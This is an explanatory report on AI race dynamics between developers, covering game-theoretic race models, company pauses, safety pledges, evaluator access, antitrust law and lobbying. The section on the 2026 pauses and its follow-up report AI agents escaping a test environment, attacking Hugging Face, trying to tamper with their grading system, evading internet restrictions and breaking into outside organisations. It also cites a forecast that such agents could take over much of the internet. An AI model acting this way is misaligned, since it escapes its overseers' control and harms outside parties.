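Open letters from employees have had mixed results. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed one against a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in 2025, and no comparable employee protest stopped it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about dangers without retaliation. By then, OpenAI had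 already released former staff from exit terms under which they could lose their shares for criticising the company. It did so after journalists exposed the terms.

Shares can discourage criticism even without such a threat. An employee whose savings are mostly in her company's shares will lose money if a release slips and the price falls. A listing weakens this incentive because she can sell her shares. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*), and most other holdings become free to sell within six months. After that, staff will give up less money by resigning in protest. They will also be better able to retire, so a company's most experienced safety researchers may leave simply because they can afford to stop working.

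## Does competition make AI developers take greater risks?

Safety researchers who stay at an AI developer have to persuade its managers to spend time on precautions while other companies work on the same technology. Garages in New York cheated more on emissions tests when they had competitors nearby, and AI developers may face similar pressure. But AI developers have more reason to be careful, because the worst AI accidents could kill their own staff and shareholders, while a garage owner barely notices the extra pollution.

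### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

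A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams compete with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If both choose the same level of safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth s, because the team's AI works with probability s, so the team gains about 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, so it loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain equals the loss when s = 0.5.

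In equilibrium, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had the same chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team that expects to win one race in five, rather than one in two, pays for its own recklessness less often but gains just as much from it. A larger µ makes the race safer, since skill then matters more than haste. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

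| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When enmity (e) is 1, a team that knows its own capability but not its rival's chooses a safety level of half that capability, so the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5 and every weaker team chooses less. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the average lead is one third. At lower enmity, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful without falling behind.

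These results depend on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its precautions once and cannot react to the others, only the winner can cause a disaster, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. The 50% figure also depends on teams seeing a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If a rival won, a developer's shareholders would lose money but survive, so their e is presumably well below 1. With e = 0.5, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take every precaution.

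### What newer models change

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed over time. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety. The firms race forever if the danger is low, but not if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

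Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy about capabilities makes it harder for firms to keep holding back, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities was safest. The results probably differ because firms in the newer model can react to each other. A firm that would slow down only if its rival did benefits from knowing what its rival is doing, just as firms that keep prices high need to see each other's prices.

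*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that companies race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Suppose that releasing a system carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would hit everybody, whichever company released it. A company that expects its rival to go ahead faces the same 10% risk whether or not it releases its own system, so it considers only what it would gain from the release. The argument fails if holding back would lead the rival to wait too, or if waiting would make the release safer.

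Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition adds to the risk of catastrophe. He considers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same pace, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would lower the risk only to 53.6%.

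In Gan's model a company goes too fast partly because it might win the market, and partly because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The contest for the market matters more in this scenario. Without it, impatience and the uncounted danger would lead a company to refuse a month's delay only if the delay lowered the cumulative hazard by less than 0.0075. At the racing pace, a month's delay lowers it by 0.083. (For small values, a hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.)

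However, Gan assumed that the companies would race this fast and then calculated how strong the contest had to be to explain it, so the calculation cannot show that real companies behave this way. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate. If the figure is 25% instead, the contest explains about 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65% in the main scenario.

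Gan also finds that if one company slows to the safer pace by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. In another of Gan's results, all companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

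There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 people in a game with at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves earned the player more but added to their own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

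The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. Further analysis showed that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and when they were behind. The evidence that players responded to an opponent's unsafe move is fairly solid, but the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game provides little evidence about dangers that everyone shares.

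### What developers have promised

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed its own framework so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One argument for making a pause conditional is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, as set out in a report that Fudan University summarises. Gan's model partly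 supports this, though in his main scenario one company's restraint still does some good.

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October contains similar reasoning. According to thezvi, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence by itself.

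The changes to the two frameworks are better evidence, because both companies made their caution depend on what competitors do. Shleifer's shoemaker does the same when a rival starts to employ children. But a company can weaken a promise it never expected to have to act on, so the changes do not show that either company has yet taken a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

Competition can also raise standards. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because others want to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He claims that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This works for practices that recruits can see and care about. It also works best for the company in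 the lead, as Amodei admits, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software when about 1,200 of them escaped the closed test environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first confirmed case of a leading AI company losing control of a model it was testing.

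OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause in work with its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

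The two-week pause probably did OpenAI little harm, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did more harm because Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available. A company that cut corners whenever it fell behind would have released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. But OpenAI had already suffered a very public accident, and another might have hurt it more than a late release, so its restraint does not show how it would treat a danger outsiders did not know about.

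On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, or later if its safety work had not progressed enough. No particular incident prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

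Anthropic found ways to limit its losses from the pause. It continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected would make up some of the lost time, and moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). It also had plenty of cash and kept selling its existing products, having released new versions of two of them on 9 November.

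Shortly before the announcement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company lost six weeks a year at this speed, it would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the old speed.

Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, points out that Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks in its prospectus, and that nobody outside the company could check the original date. It concedes that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

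Anthropic seems to have lost more from an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, but four months is long enough for a competitor to catch up.

The pauses contradict the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition prevents any company from waiting. They fit a weaker version, in which competition limits how long a company will wait. Anthropic's longest known delay came when it believed it had several months to spare, and under its revised framework, having a lead is a condition for pausing. Neither company is known to have delayed by a year, or given up its place among the leaders, for the sake of safety.

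### Accidents, convictions and advertising

Risky behaviour can have causes other than competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with OpenAI's normal safeguards deliberately switched off, and that they got out through a faulty configuration. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI noticed only after the attack that its models had been able to use a shared message board for months during training. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

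These mistakes look like ordinary organisational failures. NASA ignored warnings about Challenger's seals even though no rival was launching shuttles, and an AI developer with no competitors could also misconfigure a test. Hurry may have made the mistakes more likely by leading engineers to skip checks, but none of the accounts establishes this. If carelessness was the main cause, slower competition would help only if managers used the extra time to look for faults.

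Sincere belief in the risks could explain the companies' caution. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate claims to judge that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

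But sincere people may race too. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, someone who fears what a rival would do with a successful AI has high enmity (e), and therefore takes more risks than someone who only wants to make money. A forecaster therefore cannot infer from the sincerity of a developer's leaders whether they will slow down.

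Cynics prefer a third explanation, publicity. Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a company's fear of its own product makes the product sound powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

The sequel came out eleven days after trading began, so it cannot have raised the price at which the company sold its shares. The shares rose 15.9% on the day it appeared, but MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that afternoon, which forced many funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Investors evidently did not think the delay was a disaster, but their reaction fits a sincere gesture that did the company little harm as well as it fits a clever advertisement. A desire for publicity also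 cannot easily explain why Anthropic held back Mythos for months.

### What Amodei proposed

In September, Amodei argued that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also thought that a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio complains that he did not explain how he reached this forecast.

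He proposed three steps. Every leading developer would give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk both expressed support within days, and Altman promised to give evaluators access too (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

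The November sequel proposes that Congress pass a law, since voluntary measures do not bind everyone. The law would require testing and risk reports, and would make developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. It would also stop them from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability until their safeguards had improved to match. Anthropic promised to start with a voluntary 14-day wait after training each new model, during which it would use the model for safety and security research but not to make later models more capable.

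OpenAI replied within hours with a proposal for a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show it could handle the dangers at one level before moving to the next. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI or set any penalties. Gan calculates that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up, although audits might make development safer at a given speed.

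### Checking that a rival has slowed down

A company that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with arms control. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests left out underground ones because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

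Measuring progress is difficult even for people inside AI laboratories. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve part of the problem, and Anthropic has carried out this part of the plan, with limits. By 15 October, six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks and incidents, though it can demand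 narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised.

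The evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic chose them and pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 researchers signed a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI developers.

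METR uses its own money and says it takes none from AI companies or their executives. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic's scheme so far has none of the safeguards that Gujarat used, such as random assignment and central funding, though the company has said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

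Still, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was inconvenient for a company calling for restraint. METR's staff may also be able to check whether Anthropic delays training until January, which weakens Tech Trenches' claim that nobody outside the company can audit the date. But a rival would learn much less from these checks than from a treaty, unless every developer admitted evaluators on similar terms.

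### China

Even if every American developer slowed down, Chinese ones might not. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so they would probably keep their lead after a delay of a few weeks but could lose it after a delay of a year. He wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips.

These aims conflict. The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players may both pause, both race, or both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In a fourth case, the leader pauses while the follower hurries to catch up. In the model, this last case ends if the follower comes to think a catastrophe would be worse than it had believed, but not if its supply of chips is cut. If the model is right, sharing evidence with China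 about dangerous incidents would do more to make a pause possible than export controls, although the controls could still give American companies more time.

Neither government welcomed the September essay. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The belief that the winner takes everything makes races dangerous in the models. It also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts among the main harms of a race between the two countries.

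### Antitrust law

American companies risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to slow AI development. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

Antitrust law exists for good reason. Alder and Birch, the two chatbot companies, would both earn more if they stopped undercutting each other, and they might also earn more if they agreed to release expensive new models less often. They could describe either agreement as a safety measure.

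Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on their pace (Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He said this "sure sounds like moat digging", meaning an attempt to create barriers against new competitors.

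OpenAI does not think it needs a waiver. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation between airlines, NDTV Profit reports. He was talking about safety in general. Companies can share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour and still compete freely, but agreeing to limit the speed of development would restrict competition. OpenAI could therefore be right that the first kind of cooperation needs no waiver, and Amodei right that the second does.

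Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Lawmakers have reportedly added it to the annual defence bill. Sharing this information might help one developer avoid an accident that another has already had. But the exemption, as NDTV Profit describes it, would not let companies agree on how fast to develop AI.

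A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. It would also remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone, at least among American companies. Ferguson's objection would still apply, because a limit that suits today's leading companies could keep others from catching up.

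## How do AI developers try to shape the rules?

If a law is going to bind every AI developer, each has a reason to influence what the law requires. Since 2021, European and American lawmakers have proposed a series of rules for the most capable models, and the same few companies have lobbied on most of them. The companies' positions have changed a good deal, as have the proposals.

### From Brussels to Sacramento

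The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, was the first broad law on AI. While officials were drafting it, OpenAI urged them not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The final Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and adds more for models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations, a scale only well-funded developers can afford. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

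In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

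The bill's author, Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with a narrower one, SB 53. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that this time he appealed directly to the major AI companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It creates no new liability for catastrophes. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, and both praised it after Newsom signed it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta called the law "a positive step".

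New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The legislature's version, by Alex Bores and a colleague in the state senate, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then said they supported it.

In 2026 California enacted SB 813, which sets standards for independent organisations that assess AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic endorsed both, and OpenAI did so hours before Governor Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. A press release from the California State Senate describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad assessment can choose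 not to request one.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Vetoed |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | In use |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Did not publicly oppose | Supported | Law |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Supported the rewritten version | Supported the rewritten version | Law |
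| SB 813 (California, 2026) | Supported | Supported | Law |

OpenAI seems to have moved from opposing state rules to supporting them. But the state laws it accepted require much less than SB 1047 would have, so the bills may have changed more than OpenAI's preferences did.

### State laws and Congress

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. Technology companies have asked for this, saying that a patchwork of state rules would slow them down. Their opponents fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that the Senate has already rejected one broad version by 99 votes to 1.

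President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and joined a lawsuit that xAI had brought against Colorado, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026). Thirty-six state attorneys general signed a statement opposing broad federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

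In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, offered a compromise. Their draft bill would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would accept federal duties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists the main ones:

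- They would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes.
- They would disclose the results of their risk assessments before releasing a model.
- They would hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems.
- They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

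At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year, or about half a percent of its annual revenue. That might be enough to make a company file a report, but not to make it give up a very profitable release.

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Under the bill, the government would license competing auditors and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach. The threat of losing a licence gives auditors a reason to be accurate. But the June draft would let developers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants once did.

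A group of senators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar has been drafting a bill that may be tougher. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text when Stan wrote in September.

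OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that month that the company supported both the Obernolte–Trahan framework and the Senate proposal. "Whatever we can get through," he said, according to NDTV Profit. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, argued instead that market forces were enough, because a company would pace itself until it was confident that customers would appreciate the product. But customers may not mind a harm that falls on others, as with the New York garages.

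Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the start of December, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

### Lobbying and elections

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog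 POGO, puts the combined total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia reporting its spending under a different legal definition from the other two.

The newer AI companies are quickly catching up with older ones in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google stayed at about $6.5 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. According to third-quarter filings, Anthropic lobbied on chip exports, children's safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, security tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share safety information (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026)).

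AI companies' executives and investors have spent far more on elections, mostly through super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these groups took opposite sides in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state ones, and Public First wants stricter rules. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

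| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores' race | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

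Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections. The condition may have little effect if the gift covers other costs and frees other donors' money for campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

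Public First's spending shows that some election money supports AI regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", which is wrong, at least for elections.

It is hard to tell how much either side's spending affected the results. Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. In the primary for a New York seat in Congress, Bores lost by 39% to 35%, although his supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. His opponents' spending may have decided such a close race, but voters could have had other reasons to prefer his rival.

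Leading the Future's victory also came with setbacks. Brockman had given the group $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he cancelled the second donation after OpenAI's employees protested. Some candidates the group had backed later disagreed with it. For example, it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

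Political spending may be more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, as well as a majority in the House and the president's signature. Opponents can stop it at any one of these points. Campaign groups can also influence lawmakers they don't fund, if those lawmakers fear becoming the next target. However, lawmakers also have reason to fear voters, two-thirds of whom told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

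### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, while legislatures debated AI rules, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request, such as testing their models for dangers and sharing information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well the companies had kept them.

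They broke the commitments into 30 specific indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal a model. For each indicator, a company scored 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if not. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first companies.

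The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. The average score in this area was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

These scores measure what companies published rather than what they did. A company might protect its weights very well but score poorly because it keeps the details secret so that thieves cannot study them. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own. Another company might score well for an impressive policy it does not follow, and outsiders may find out only when someone resigns, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed a company's behaviour or it would have done the same things anyway.

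Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and let the public check whether companies have kept them. A narrower group of companies signed the September 2026 White House accord on safety controls and audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They also promised supervision by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

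A company that broke its promises might still get into legal trouble. America's Federal Trade Commission can punish firms that deceive consumers, and has accused Google of deceiving them about privacy. It could in principle act against a developer that falsely advertised passing the accord's audits. But the offence would be the false claim, so a company could avoid it by making fewer public claims.

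### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear, called this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said it was damaging start-ups. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission made a similar charge of "moat digging". On this view, large developers want rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

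The restraint theory is more flattering to developers, and it predicts different laws. It holds that developers want to be more careful but that none can slow down alone without falling behind, so they ask the government to restrain them all.

| | Moat theory | Restraint theory |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | Covered by costly rules | Exempt unless they build dangerous models |
| Models that anyone can download | Harder to release, whatever the danger | Same standard of safety as other models |
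| Liability for accidents | Protection for established companies | Equal liability for every developer |

The treatment of small companies counts against the moat theory, because a company trying to keep out newcomers would not ask for rules that exempt nearly all of them. SB 53 exempts most start-ups and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to Briefly's *Newsom signs bill specifically targeting a handful of Bay Area tech giants*. The June 2026 draft used the same threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's duties also depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

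A weaker version of the moat theory is still plausible, because the rules could burden medium-sized challengers more than the largest developers. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That would be 4% of revenue for a developer that had just reached the threshold, but about 0.03% for Anthropic. Duties that increased with a developer's size would reduce this disadvantage.

Rules on downloadable models, usually called open models, provide less clear evidence of developers' motives. The EU's Act excuses these models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, and SB 53 has no special rule against them. But a power to block unsafe releases, as in the Senate draft, would probably affect them most, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and its developer cannot take it back. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access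 to models that they keep on their own computers, so such a rule would help them against developers that give models away. The rule would also make sense to a regulator with no interest in helping either company, so supporting it does not reveal a developer's motive.

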